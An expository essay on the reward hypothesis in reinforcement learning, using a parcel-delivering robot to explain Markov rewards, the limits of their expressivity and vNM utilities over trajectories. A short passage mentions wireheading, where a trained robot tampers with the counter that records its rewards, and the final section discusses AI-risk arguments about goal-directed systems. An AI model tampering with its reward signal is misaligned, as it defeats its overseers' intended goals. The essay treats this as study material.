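# The Reward Hypothesis as a Claim About Preferences Over Trajectories

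## The reward hypothesis and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward hypothesis, in the words of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". The scalar signal is the reward, one number per step. If Sutton is right, then for any goal, such as winning at chess, keeping a patient alive or running a bakery, there is some way to assign rewards so that pursuing the goal is the same as collecting the largest expected total.

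Sutton put the sentence on a web page titled "The reward hypothesis" in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) cites that page, Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto, and a 2017 piece by Michael Littman, another reinforcement-learning researcher. The paper's conference slides credit the wording to Sutton and Littman jointly.

The reward hypothesis matters most when combined with a definition of intelligence. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." If he is right, and if every goal amounts to maximizing some expected sum of rewards, then a program that could maximize any reward in any environment could achieve any goal, and would have the whole computational part of that ability. Bowling and colleagues conclude that solving reinforcement learning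 would be sufficient for building AI. They add in a footnote that it may also be necessary, since a system that achieved every goal would have to maximize expected reward at least implicitly.

Sutton takes McCarthy's half of the argument seriously and wrote a 2020 paper about it, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. McCarthy was more guarded. Asked whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on human intelligence, he answers "Not yet", because nobody can say in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. The argument also shows only that some reward represents each goal. Finding the reward that represents a goal somebody actually has is a separate, hard problem.

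### A robot with a parcel

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) describes a model of the decision maker that AI shares with psychology, economics, control theory and neuroscience. The model contains nothing specific to any organism or world, but its terms are easier to learn with a specific world in mind.

Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel from a depot to an office upstairs. Its control program is the agent. The environment is everything the program cannot change at will, including the building, the lift and even the robot's own wheels. At each step the environment is in some state, which in this example is the robot's location. The agent receives an observation, which may contain less information than the state. If the camera image shows the same grey wall on the landing and in the basement, the two states produce the same observation, and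 the agent cannot tell which one it is in. From here on, we assume that every place has a readable sign, so the observation identifies the state. After receiving the observation, the agent chooses an action.

The robot can take the stairs from the depot to a landing and climb from there to the office. It can also take a faulty lift, which opens at the office half the time and in the basement the other half. A ramp leads from the basement up to the landing. The job ends when the robot unloads in the office. A transition is an observation paired with the action the robot takes after it, such as (depot, stairs), and a trajectory is a finite sequence of transitions.

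A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, based on what the agent has seen so far. The two policies in the example are "take the stairs" and "take the lift". Together, a policy and an environment determine a probability distribution over trajectories, which decision theorists call a lottery. The stairs policy always produces the same trajectory, while the lift policy produces one of two trajectories with equal probability.

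Suppose the reward is −1 for every transition that moves the robot and +10 for unloading. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on.

| Trajectory | Rewards | Plain sum | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (depot, stairs), (landing, climb), (office, unload) | −1, −1, 10 | 8 | 6.20 |
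| (depot, lift), (office, unload) | −1, 10 | 9 | 8.00 |
| (depot, lift), (basement, ramp), (landing, climb), (office, unload) | −1, −1, −1, 10 | 7 | 4.58 |

Without a discount, the lift has an expected return of (9 + 7)/2 = 8, the same as the stairs. With γ = 0.9, the lift is slightly better, at 6.29 compared with 6.20 for the stairs. The lift is better for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because its advantage is γ(1 − γ)(5.5 − 5γ), which is positive throughout that range.

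The building is a Markov decision process, so the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Climbing from the landing leads to the office no matter how the robot reached the landing. If the lift wore out a little with every ride, the state could no longer be just the robot's location, but it could be the location together with the number of rides so far.

A Markov reward, similarly, depends only on the current transition. The +10 for unloading is one example. But suppose damp in the basement ruins the parcel, so that delivery is worth something only if the parcel stayed out of the basement. A reward of 10 for unloading "unless the robot came through the basement" is not Markov, because (office, unload) is the same transition whichever way the robot came. The designer can instead keep the 10 for unloading and subtract an extra 10 from the reward for (basement,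 ramp). A robot that goes through the basement ends up with −3 under either scheme, and the returns of the other trajectories don't change. So a Markov reward can sometimes express a goal that depends on the past. Most of what there is to prove about the hypothesis is which goals can be rewritten this way.

### What the sentence leaves open

Sutton's sentence is informal, so nobody can prove or refute it before deciding what its phrases mean. Bowling and colleagues specify the meanings by listing assumptions. Their readings are sensible, but others are possible.

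Bowling and colleagues interpret "goals and purposes" as a preference relation, a rule that determines, for any two lotteries over trajectories, whether the first is at least as good as the second. The relation is defined without reference to the environment. It covers even trajectories that the building rules out, such as one in which the stairs lead straight to the office. The environment only limits which lotteries a policy can bring about. Bowling and colleagues find it unsatisfying to define a goal as a ranking of policies, or ways to behave, because the goal would then already contain the behaviour and the agent would need little intelligence to carry it out.

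The word "received" leaves open whose preferences these are. They may be the agent's own, and then the agent must be able to compute the reward from what it observes. Or they may belong to a designer who watches the process, perhaps sees more than the agent does, and sends it a number. For example, a sender who can open the parcel and feel whether it is damp can reward the robot for keeping it dry, even if the robot cannot detect damp.

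The table has already shown why "cumulative sum" needs a reading, since the plain sum makes stairs and lift equal and the discounted sum does not. For tasks without an end, researchers also use the average reward per step. Bowling and colleagues cover these cases with one formula, in which the discount is a function of the transition instead of a constant:

$$V_n^{\pi} = E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\gamma(t_j)\right) r(t_i)\right]$$

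Here $V_n^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy π over its first n transitions, $t_i$ is the i-th transition, and the product is taken over the discounts of all the transitions before it. If γ is 1 everywhere, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting. If γ is 0 for some transition, rewards after that transition don't count, as when a game ends.

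In an endless task, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 both have an infinite undiscounted sum, although the second is plainly better. Bowling and colleagues therefore compare running totals: π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if, from some step N onwards, $V_n^{\pi_1} \geq V_n^{\pi_2}$. This rule cannot rank a policy that earns nothing against one whose running total swings between +1 and −1 for ever, because neither total stays at least as high as the other. Bowling and colleagues use the same "from some step onwards" test to derive preferences over policies from preferences over lotteries, so they at least treat goals and rewards the same way in endless tasks.

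"Well thought of" is the vaguest phrase. On a lenient reading, a reward expresses a goal if the policy with the highest expected return is one that the goal ranks highest. Bowling and colleagues also require the goal and the reward to agree on every pair of policies. Suppose the sender prefers the stairs to the lift, and the lift to a robot that stands idle in the depot. If the reward is −20 for entering the lift and 0 for idling, the stairs still have the highest return, 8, but idling has 0 and the lift −11. If the stairs are then blocked, a robot that maximizes this reward will stand idle in the depot, even though the sender would rather it took the lift.

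The hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every preference relation. Suppose a sender prefers the stairs to the lift, the lift to idling, and idling to the stairs. No numbers can reproduce these preferences, because the number for the stairs would have to be greater than itself, though few people would call such preferences a goal. Bowling and colleagues therefore identify the conditions a preference relation must meet for a Markov reward to match it. These are the four vNM axioms (von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences over lotteries) and one condition about time.

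### Two claims it is easily mistaken for

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton published *Reward is enough*, a title that has caused some confusion. The paper's thesis is about where abilities such as language and perception come from. It proposes that a single generic objective, maximizing reward, could produce nearly all of them along the way, without a separate objective for each, such as parsing and tagging for language or object recognition for perception.

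Neither claim implies the other. A reward can state the parcel robot's goal perfectly, and the robot will still never learn to talk, because it doesn't need to talk to do its work in the building. Conversely, even if some human purposes can't be expressed as a reward, an agent that maximizes the food it gathers in a crowded and changing world might still acquire sight, memory and perhaps language. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximization fails to explain knowledge, perception, language, imitation and several other things. If he is right, the 2021 thesis is seriously weakened but the reward hypothesis is unaffected, since one can state a goal without explaining how anything learns to perceive. In *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides on the 2021 paper, the lecturer offers "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title. That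 seems right, and it connects the two claims, because one needs the reward hypothesis to get from "goals" back to "reward".

In the hypothesis, reward is a way to state a goal. The hypothesis doesn't predict what goes on inside the agent, so it doesn't imply that a system trained on a reward will come to want that reward. Training uses the reward to adjust a policy, and what the adjusted policy then pursues is an empirical question. The parcel robot might pick up the habit of climbing any stairs it sees and keep climbing after its owner has switched the rewards off. Or it might learn to tamper with the counter that records the rewards, a failure known as wireheading. In the comments under *reward is not enough*, a LessWrong forum post, a reader asks how a reward-trained system would avoid wireheading and is told "unreliably, at least by default", with the remark that some humans are hedonists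 and others aren't. Reward also need not be a feeling. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a 2023 session in which Sutton and Julia Haas, an ethics researcher at DeepMind, discussed how reward differs from pleasure and pain. A proof that some reward matches a given preference relation would not settle any of these questions.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Doubling every reward in the parcel example doubles every return but does not change the ranking of the lotteries. Abel and Ho treat reward as a notation for preferences. On this view, a goal is a preference relation over lotteries of trajectories, and the reward hypothesis becomes the question of which such relations a reward can represent.

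## Goals as rankings of policies or rankings of trajectories

A goal can rank either trajectories or policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which goals of either kind a Markov reward can express. In their set-up, a designer, Alice, wants a learning agent, Bob, to carry out a task. Alice first defines the task in whatever terms she likes, perhaps using knowledge that Bob will never have. She then has to convey it to Bob through rewards alone. Because Alice defines the task before choosing any rewards, one can check whether a reward matches it.

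Alice could simply name the best policy, but that leaves a lot out. Take a small grid of squares in which one square is the goal and another is on fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, an agent that walks straight into the fire and an agent that stays at the start for ever have both failed, and nothing in the task makes the fire worse. Abel and colleagues let Alice define a task in three richer ways:

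- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
- an ordering of policies, for example into great, good and disastrous ones, which may leave some pairs uncompared;
- an ordering of trajectories of one fixed length, for example to ask for the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. A reward expresses an ordering of policies if their expected returns from the start state follow that order. There are two criteria for expressing a set of acceptable policies. Under the "equal" criterion, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest expected return, and every other policy must have a lower one. The looser "range" criterion allows acceptable policies to differ in expected return, as long as every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one.

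Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of these types of task, some environment contains a task that no Markov reward expresses. The newer paper by Abel and Ho informally restates the result as if every finite environment contained such a set of policies. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses every possible set.

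### Two worlds with two states

Most of the argument rests on two small counterexamples. Each has a start state s₀, another state s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The policy π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other three policies are named the same way.

In what Bowling and colleagues later called the steady-state case, Alice accepts only π₂₁. Both π₂₁ and π₂₂ take a₂ in s₀, which keeps the agent in s₀, so they differ only in s₁, a state neither policy reaches. Both collect r(s₀, a₂) at every step and have the return r(s₀, a₂)/(1 − γ), so no choice of reward can give them different returns.

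The same thing happens in the parcel building. Suppose two robots take the stairs and never enter the basement. If they were in the basement, one would take the ramp and the other would stand idle. An owner who accepts only the first robot has a preference that no sum of rewards can express.

In the entailment case, the agent visits both states. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms every night and should leave the light on in exactly one of them. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, which take different actions in the two rooms. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first room, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the second.

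| Policy | Acceptable? | Return over two steps |
|---|---|---|
| π₁₂ | yes | x₁ + γy₂ |
| π₂₁ | yes | x₂ + γy₁ |
| π₁₁ | no | x₁ + γy₁ |
| π₂₂ | no | x₂ + γy₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to x₁ + x₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first total would be larger. The totals are equal, so no reward works. Each policy here produces a single trajectory, so the result also holds for orderings of trajectories. If the robot goes round the rooms forever, the discounted number of visits to each room replaces the weights 1 and γ, and the totals are still equal. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount or the transition probabilities does not help.

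A Markov reward fails here because it rewards the light in one room regardless of what the robot does in the other. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to temporal γ-indifference, their condition about time. A more familiar task of this general kind is to keep walking in the same direction across a grid. Four policies do this, one per direction, and no Markov reward ranks just those four above all the others.

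The two-room world also shows how the criteria differ. Suppose every policy is acceptable except π₂₂, which leaves both lights off. A reward of 1 for switching on a light and 0 for leaving it off gives the acceptable policies returns of 1 + γ, 1 and γ, and gives π₂₂ a return of 0, so the range criterion holds. No reward satisfies the equal criterion, because the three acceptable policies tie only if x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂, and then π₂₂ ties with them too. Rewards can express 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of policies in this world under the equal criterion and 13 under the range criterion. No reward expresses "exactly one light" or "both lights or neither" under either criterion.

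### Finding a reward when there is one

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is linear in the rewards. For each policy, one first computes how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=p_1^{\pi}(s,a)+\gamma\,p_2^{\pi}(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_3^{\pi}(s,a)+\cdots, \qquad V^\pi=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

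Here $p_k^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that the k-th transition under policy π is (s, a). The visit counts ρ follow from the environment and the policy, so the rewards r(s, a) are the only unknowns. Each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality with a margin ε, and linear programming finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. In the two-room world, the requirements that π₁₂ beat π₁₁ by ε and that π₂₁ beat π₂₂ by ε add up to 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be positive and no Markov reward expresses the task.

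To ensure that every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, the method needs to compare the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in a single state. This can avoid a very large number of comparisons. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only 8 such neighbours. The fringe is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If the acceptable policies beat the fringe, a path of such changes that starts from an acceptable policy can't enter the fringe, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A path from an unacceptable policy must then pass through the fringe before it reaches the acceptable set. Since the return never falls along the path, the unacceptable policy is no better than a fringe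 policy, which every acceptable policy beats.

The running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. But a complete ordering of policies is a list whose length grows exponentially with the number of states, so the running time can also grow exponentially with the number of states. The polynomial bound also requires that rewards be free to take any value. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general.

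Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by running the method on 200 random sets of policies for each setting they tried. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, rewards could express some of the sets but not all. They could express clearly more sets under the range criterion than under the equal criterion, and the share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike.

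We can make a rough estimate for the default setting by assuming that every policy visits all four states. Any policy that mixes the choices of two optimal policies is then also optimal, so under the equal criterion a reward can express a pair only if the two policies differ in exactly one state. That is true of 324 of the 3,240 possible pairs, or one in ten. The failures therefore aren't confined to contrived examples, though a random pair of policies probably doesn't resemble anything a person would want.

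In another experiment, Abel and colleagues trained an agent in the grid with the fire, where it slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies are so cautious that, next to the fire, they steer in a safe direction and rely on slipping to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action based on experience. Over 50 runs of 250 ten-step episodes, the reward from the linear program quickly led it to an acceptable policy. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led it to slightly different behaviour. This shows that the constructed reward works in training, but not that it is the better reward, because it was designed to favour the policies Alice had already chosen.

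### Any single policy has a reward

If the goal is just to obtain one particular policy, a reward that encodes that policy always works. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, construct such a reward by giving +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes in the current state, and −1 whenever it takes any other. In an endless task, the prescribed policy receives +1 at every step, and no policy can receive more. So on this reading the reward hypothesis is true for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, agree, and call the problem "rather trivial" under this definition.

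This is consistent with the steady-state case, where the construction makes both π₂₁ and π₂₂ optimal, but Alice wanted only π₂₁ to be optimal.

The construction's weakness shows when the agent departs from the prescribed policy. In the parcel building, suppose the policy prescribes taking the stairs from the depot, the ramp from the basement and the climb from the landing, and unloading in the office. With +1 for each of these actions and −1 for the lift, the plain sums are 3 for the stairs, 0 for a lift ride straight to the office and 2 for a ride that ends in the basement. The stairs rank highest, as intended, but the reward ranks the detour through the basement above the direct ride because the detour contains more of the prescribed actions.

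If the way out of the basement had five more obedient steps, the lift would have an expected return of (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5, which is higher than that of the stairs. Rewards of 0 and −1 fix this in tasks that end, but both lift rides then score −1, so the reward no longer distinguishes which is worse.

This matters because training often doesn't find the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate give the example of robotics, where finding a globally optimal policy is typically not feasible. The reward then has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce, so they conclude that a task should be an ordering of all policies. For the same reason, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) use this standard to compare 17 ways of stating an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

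The construction also shows why Bowling and colleagues object to goals that already specify the behaviour. To write down the +1s for chess, Alice would need to know the best move in every position. She would then have solved chess herself, and Bob would only have to look up her answers.

### Ranking what happens

An ordering of all policies would cover the imperfect ones, but to produce it Alice would still have to work out what each policy does, which depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues give an example of this dependence, although they use it to prove something else.

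An agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In one building, action a₁ keeps it in the same room and a₂ moves it to the other. In a second building, the effects are swapped. Alice accepts the policies that take a₁ in room 1 and a₂ in room 2. In the first building, an agent following these policies ends up in room 1 and stays there, so a reward of +1 for being in room 1 and −1 for being in room 2 expresses the task. In the second building, the agent ends up in room 2, so the signs have to be reversed. No single reward for being in a room works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit.

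The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. A reward of +1 for each prescribed action would work in both buildings, but an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would settle in a different room in each. If Alice cares about where the agent ends up, a preference for trajectories that stay in room 1 captures the same goal in both buildings, which the same set of policies does not. The agent then has to learn which action achieves that goal.

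Like Bowling and colleagues, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define goals as preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories. They use the environment to determine which trajectories are possible, but ignore how probable each one is. Since a trajectory includes actions, these preferences can depend on more than the final result. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess, where only the end matters, with figure skating and diving, where the judges care about the whole performance.

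The ranking must also extend from trajectories to lotteries over them. Suppose the parcel's owner ranks a lift ride straight to the office above the stairs, and the stairs above a ride that ends in the basement. That ordering doesn't settle whether the robot should take the lift, because the lift is a gamble between the best and the worst outcome. Abel and colleagues also require trajectories of a fixed length, which rules out comparing the direct ride, with two transitions, to the stairs, with three. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh regard all such task definitions as incomplete specifications of preferences that can usually be completed in more than one way. A full preference relation over lotteries compares any two outcomes, whether certain or risky.

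Preferences over policies then follow from preferences over lotteries. If e(oᵢ | …) is the probability of the next observation given everything before it, and π(aᵢ | …) the probability of the next action, then the probability of a trajectory of n transitions is

$$D_n^{\pi}(o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_n,a_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i\mid o_1,a_1,\ldots,a_{i-1})\;\pi(a_i\mid o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_i)$$

Bowling and colleagues compare these lotteries with their "from some step onwards" test, which rules out the steady-state case. Under π₂₁ and π₂₂ the agent only ever observes s₀, where both policies take a₂. Every possible trajectory therefore has the same factors in its product under both policies, so the two lotteries are identical for every n, and Alice has to be indifferent between the policies. Her wish to accept one and reject the other isn't a preference over what happens, and Bowling and colleagues conclude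 that it violates their assumption about how policies inherit preferences.

The trajectory reading excludes only preferences about situations that are certain never to arise. That seems a small loss, though one could object that it just defines the counterexample away. The owner of the parcel robot may have a good reason to care what it would do in the basement, for instance because somebody might carry it down there, but then the basement is reachable. Suppose that on 1% of trips a porter takes the robot from the stairs to the basement. With the original rewards of −1 per move, +10 for unloading and 0 for standing idle, the robot that takes the ramp has an expected return of 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 7 = 7.99, and the robot that stands idle there has 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 1 = 7.91. Their expected returns differ if there is any chance of ending up in the basement, however small.

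Defining goals as rankings of trajectories removes the easier of the two counterexamples but not the entailment case. "Exactly one light" is still a valid preference over trajectories, since anyone who watches the robot for one night can see whether it complied.

### What could have happened

Some goals, however, seem to be about possibilities. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep the option of going back but not to use it. Suppose the parcel robot takes the stairs, climbs to the office and unloads. In one building the landing door stays open behind it, and in another the door locks. The trajectory is the same in both: (depot, stairs), (landing, climb), (office, unload). The robot obeys the instruction only in the first building, so no ranking of these trajectories can be right for both. The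 problem arises because the goal is stated before the environment is known, which was the main advantage of using trajectories.

Adding information to the observations solves the problem for a single door. If a sign on the landing shows whether the door is locked, the trajectories differ and the owner can rank them. A designer who sees more than the agent could supply the same information through the reward. In general, though, somebody has to work out which states the robot could still get back from, and that requires knowing the environment. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such a goal in any one known environment, but that no single reward does so in all environments unless the goal doesn't actually depend on possibilities.

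Another reply is that people value the ability to return because they might need to use it. The owner could then prefer trajectories in which the robot comes back when called, and a locked door would count against a policy in proportion to the chance of a call. That probably covers most practical reasons for such instructions, but not the case of an owner who wants the way back kept open even if nobody will ever call.

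So preferences over trajectories don't cover everything that people might mean by a goal. Rankings of policies in a known environment do cover these cases, but, as Subramani and colleagues note, an ordering of policies can express any objective by definition. Defining goals as policy rankings therefore can't explain why some goals have a reward and others don't.

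## A utility for every trajectory

A preference relation over lotteries of trajectories can sometimes be replaced by numbers. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found four conditions, the vNM axioms, under which ranking lotteries by preference is the same as ranking them by the average of a number assigned to each prize. The prizes can be anything, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, like Bowling and colleagues, take them to be trajectories.

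### The four axioms

Let A, B and C be any lotteries over trajectories, including lotteries that produce one trajectory for certain. A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C runs A with probability p and C otherwise.

Completeness means that for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The parcel's owner must be able to compare a dry parcel that arrives an hour late with a damp one that arrives on time. She may judge them equal, but that differs from having no view, which completeness rules out. Some people may have no view on how justice compares with mercy, and a later section deals with outcomes that nobody can rank.

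Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It rules out circular preferences like the sender's in the first section.

Independence concerns lotteries that share a part. For every p strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succeq B \iff pA+(1-p)C \;\succeq\; pB+(1-p)C$$

Suppose the owner prefers the robot to take the stairs rather than the lift. She then learns that there is a 30% chance of a fire alarm, in which case the robot will stay in the depot whichever route she chose. If her preferences satisfy independence, she still prefers the stairs, because her choice matters only if the alarm doesn't sound, and then she faces the original comparison. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the same argument with a coin that has landed but that nobody has seen. (Their formal statement also allows the shared part to have probability 1, presumably by mistake, since this would force every pair of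 lotteries to tie.) Goals that cap one quantity while maximizing another can break independence.

Continuity means that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Suppose the owner ranks the stairs between a lift ride straight to the office and a ride that ends in the basement. Then the owner is indifferent between the stairs and the lift at some probability of the direct ride. With the plain sums of 9, 8 and 7 from the first section, that probability is one half. An owner who would accept no risk of the basement, however small, violates continuity.

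### Building the utility

The vNM theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility u, one number for each trajectory, such that

$$A \succeq B \iff u(A)\ge u(B), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big)=\sum_i p_i\,u(h_i)$$

Here the hᵢ are trajectories and the pᵢ are their probabilities, so the utility of a lottery is the average utility of the trajectories it may produce, weighted by probability. The proof also provides a way to measure the utility.

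Suppose there are only two transitions, a and b, and trajectories have at most two steps. That makes seven trajectories, including the empty one. The owner ranks the empty trajectory worst and "b then a" best. We give them utilities of 0 and 3, respectively, but any two numbers would work as long as the best trajectory gets the larger one.

We then offer her a choice between b for certain and a gamble that produces "b then a" with probability p and nothing otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 1/3, b has the same utility as that gamble, which is 1/3 × 3 = 1. We find the utilities of the other trajectories in the same way.

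| Trajectory | Break-even chance of "b then a" | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1/3 | 1 |
| a | 2/3 | 2 |
| b then b | 2/3 | 2 |
| a then b | 5/6 | 2.5 |
| a then a | 1 | 3 |
| b then a | 1 | 3 |

Few people could name such odds outright, so Bowling and colleagues' algorithm sorts the trajectories from worst to best and then finds each break-even point by repeated halving. For a, the owner first prefers a to an even gamble. She prefers the gamble when its chance is 3/4, a when it is 5/8, and the gamble again when it is 11/16. These four answers put the break-even point between 5/8 and 11/16, and ten would locate it to within a thousandth.

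We still have to show that averages of these numbers rank all lotteries correctly. Continuity ensures that every trajectory has a break-even gamble. Independence ensures that a gamble with a higher chance of the best trajectory is better, so there is only one break-even chance. It also lets us replace any trajectory inside a lottery with its break-even gamble without making the lottery better or worse. After all the replacements, only the best and worst trajectories are left, and the lottery with the higher total chance of the best one is better.

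For example, consider an even lottery between "a then b" and b. After the replacements, its chance of producing "b then a" is ½ × 5/6 + ½ × 1/3 = 7/12. The trajectory a is worth an 8/12 chance of "b then a", so the owner prefers getting a for certain to playing the lottery. We never asked her to compare the two, but completeness and transitivity let us work out her preference from the answers she gave.

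The converse is easier to prove. If someone ranks lotteries by average utility, they can compare every pair, and their preferences have no cycles. Adding the same term (1 − p)u(C) to both sides of a comparison can't reverse it, which gives independence. If u(A) is greater than u(C), the break-even chance for continuity is (u(B) − u(C))/(u(A) − u(C)).

When trajectories can be of any length, there may be no best one, but the method still works with two reference trajectories. Suppose some longer trajectory h is better than "b then a", and the owner finds "b then a" exactly as good as an even chance of h or nothing. Then u(h) is 6.

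The utility is unique except for its scale and its zero point. We could have given the empty trajectory 10 and "b then a" 70. Then b would have a utility of 30, a would have 50 and "a then b" 60, and the ranking of lotteries would be the same. Degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. On both utility scales, the step from b up to a is twice as large as the step from "a then b" up to "b then a". But the utility of a is twice that of b only on the scale where the empty trajectory has 0. Even there, the numbers describe which gambles the owner would accept, so they don't imply that she would be twice as pleased with a as with b.

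From here on we keep the empty trajectory at 0.

### A reward that depends on the whole past

A utility belongs to a whole trajectory, while a reward arrives at each step. To turn one into the other, Bowling and colleagues set the reward for a transition t after a past h to the change in utility that t brings about:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

Here h · t is the trajectory h followed by t. In the example, the rewards are as follows.

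| Past | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 2 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 2 | 1 |

For "a then b" the rewards are 2 and 0.5, which add up to its utility of 2.5. The undiscounted sum of the rewards equals the utility for a trajectory of any length, because every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the utility of the full trajectory minus that of the empty trajectory, and the empty trajectory has utility 0. The expected sum over the first n steps is the utility of the lottery that the policy produces, so ranking policies by this expected sum matches the preferences over them.

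So if a reward may depend on the whole past, the reward hypothesis is true of every goal that satisfies the vNM axioms. For example, no Markov reward can express the task of leaving the light on in exactly one of two rooms, but a reward that depends on the past can. The robot gets 0 in the first room, whatever it does there, and 1 in the second if it does the opposite of what it did in the first.

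The lights need only one bit of memory, but other goals need much more. With two transitions, a and b, there are seven trajectories of up to two steps, over two million of up to twenty steps, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of up to a hundred. The axioms don't connect the utilities of different trajectories, so a designer may have to specify each utility separately. A Markov reward needs only one number for a and one for b, however long the task lasts.

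Whoever computes the reward must also remember everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Even if someone else computes the reward, the agent may still need memory, because its best action can depend on the past. In an example by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an agent passes through one of two states, arrives at a junction and chooses one of two exits. The vNM axioms allow the owner to prefer one exit after the first state and the other after the second. The agent then has to remember which state it passed through, because the junction is the same either way.

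Giving every trajectory its own utility also makes learning harder. An agent in a long task may never see the same trajectory twice, and if the utilities are unrelated, what it has learned about one trajectory doesn't help with the next.

### The triviality objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a utility that assigns a separate number to every trajectory can fit any behaviour. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes utility if the trajectory containing its exact twitches has utility 1 and every other trajectory has utility 0. The same construction works for a bottle cap. A utility that is the same for every trajectory makes all behaviour optimal, including random behaviour.

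If the reward can depend on the past, the previous section's trick of rewarding each prescribed action works for every deterministic policy, including those that depend on more than the current state.

Shah was criticizing an argument about AI risk, that a very capable system will look like an expected utility maximizer and will therefore pursue some goal in a dangerous way. He agrees that a capable system with the wrong goal would be dangerous. But he denies that one can infer a goal from the fact that a utility function fits the system's behaviour, because some utility function fits any behaviour. If he is right, finding a reward that a system maximizes doesn't show that the system has a goal.

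A LessWrong post, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but says it misses a connection. It calls behaviour goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model the system as maximizing a utility. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world and picks the action with the best consequences would be longer and predict no better. By contrast, most people best predict a chess program's next move by asking what they would do to win.

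Shah replied in the comments that this proves too much if it is meant to show danger. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't fear a takeover. The example works against the version of the account that depends on what the observer knows, but has less force against the version based on the shortest predictive program, because that program's length depends on the programming language only up to a constant. Another commenter noted, in effect, that finding the shortest program may be harder than working out what the system will do. The account is therefore more useful as a definition than as a test.

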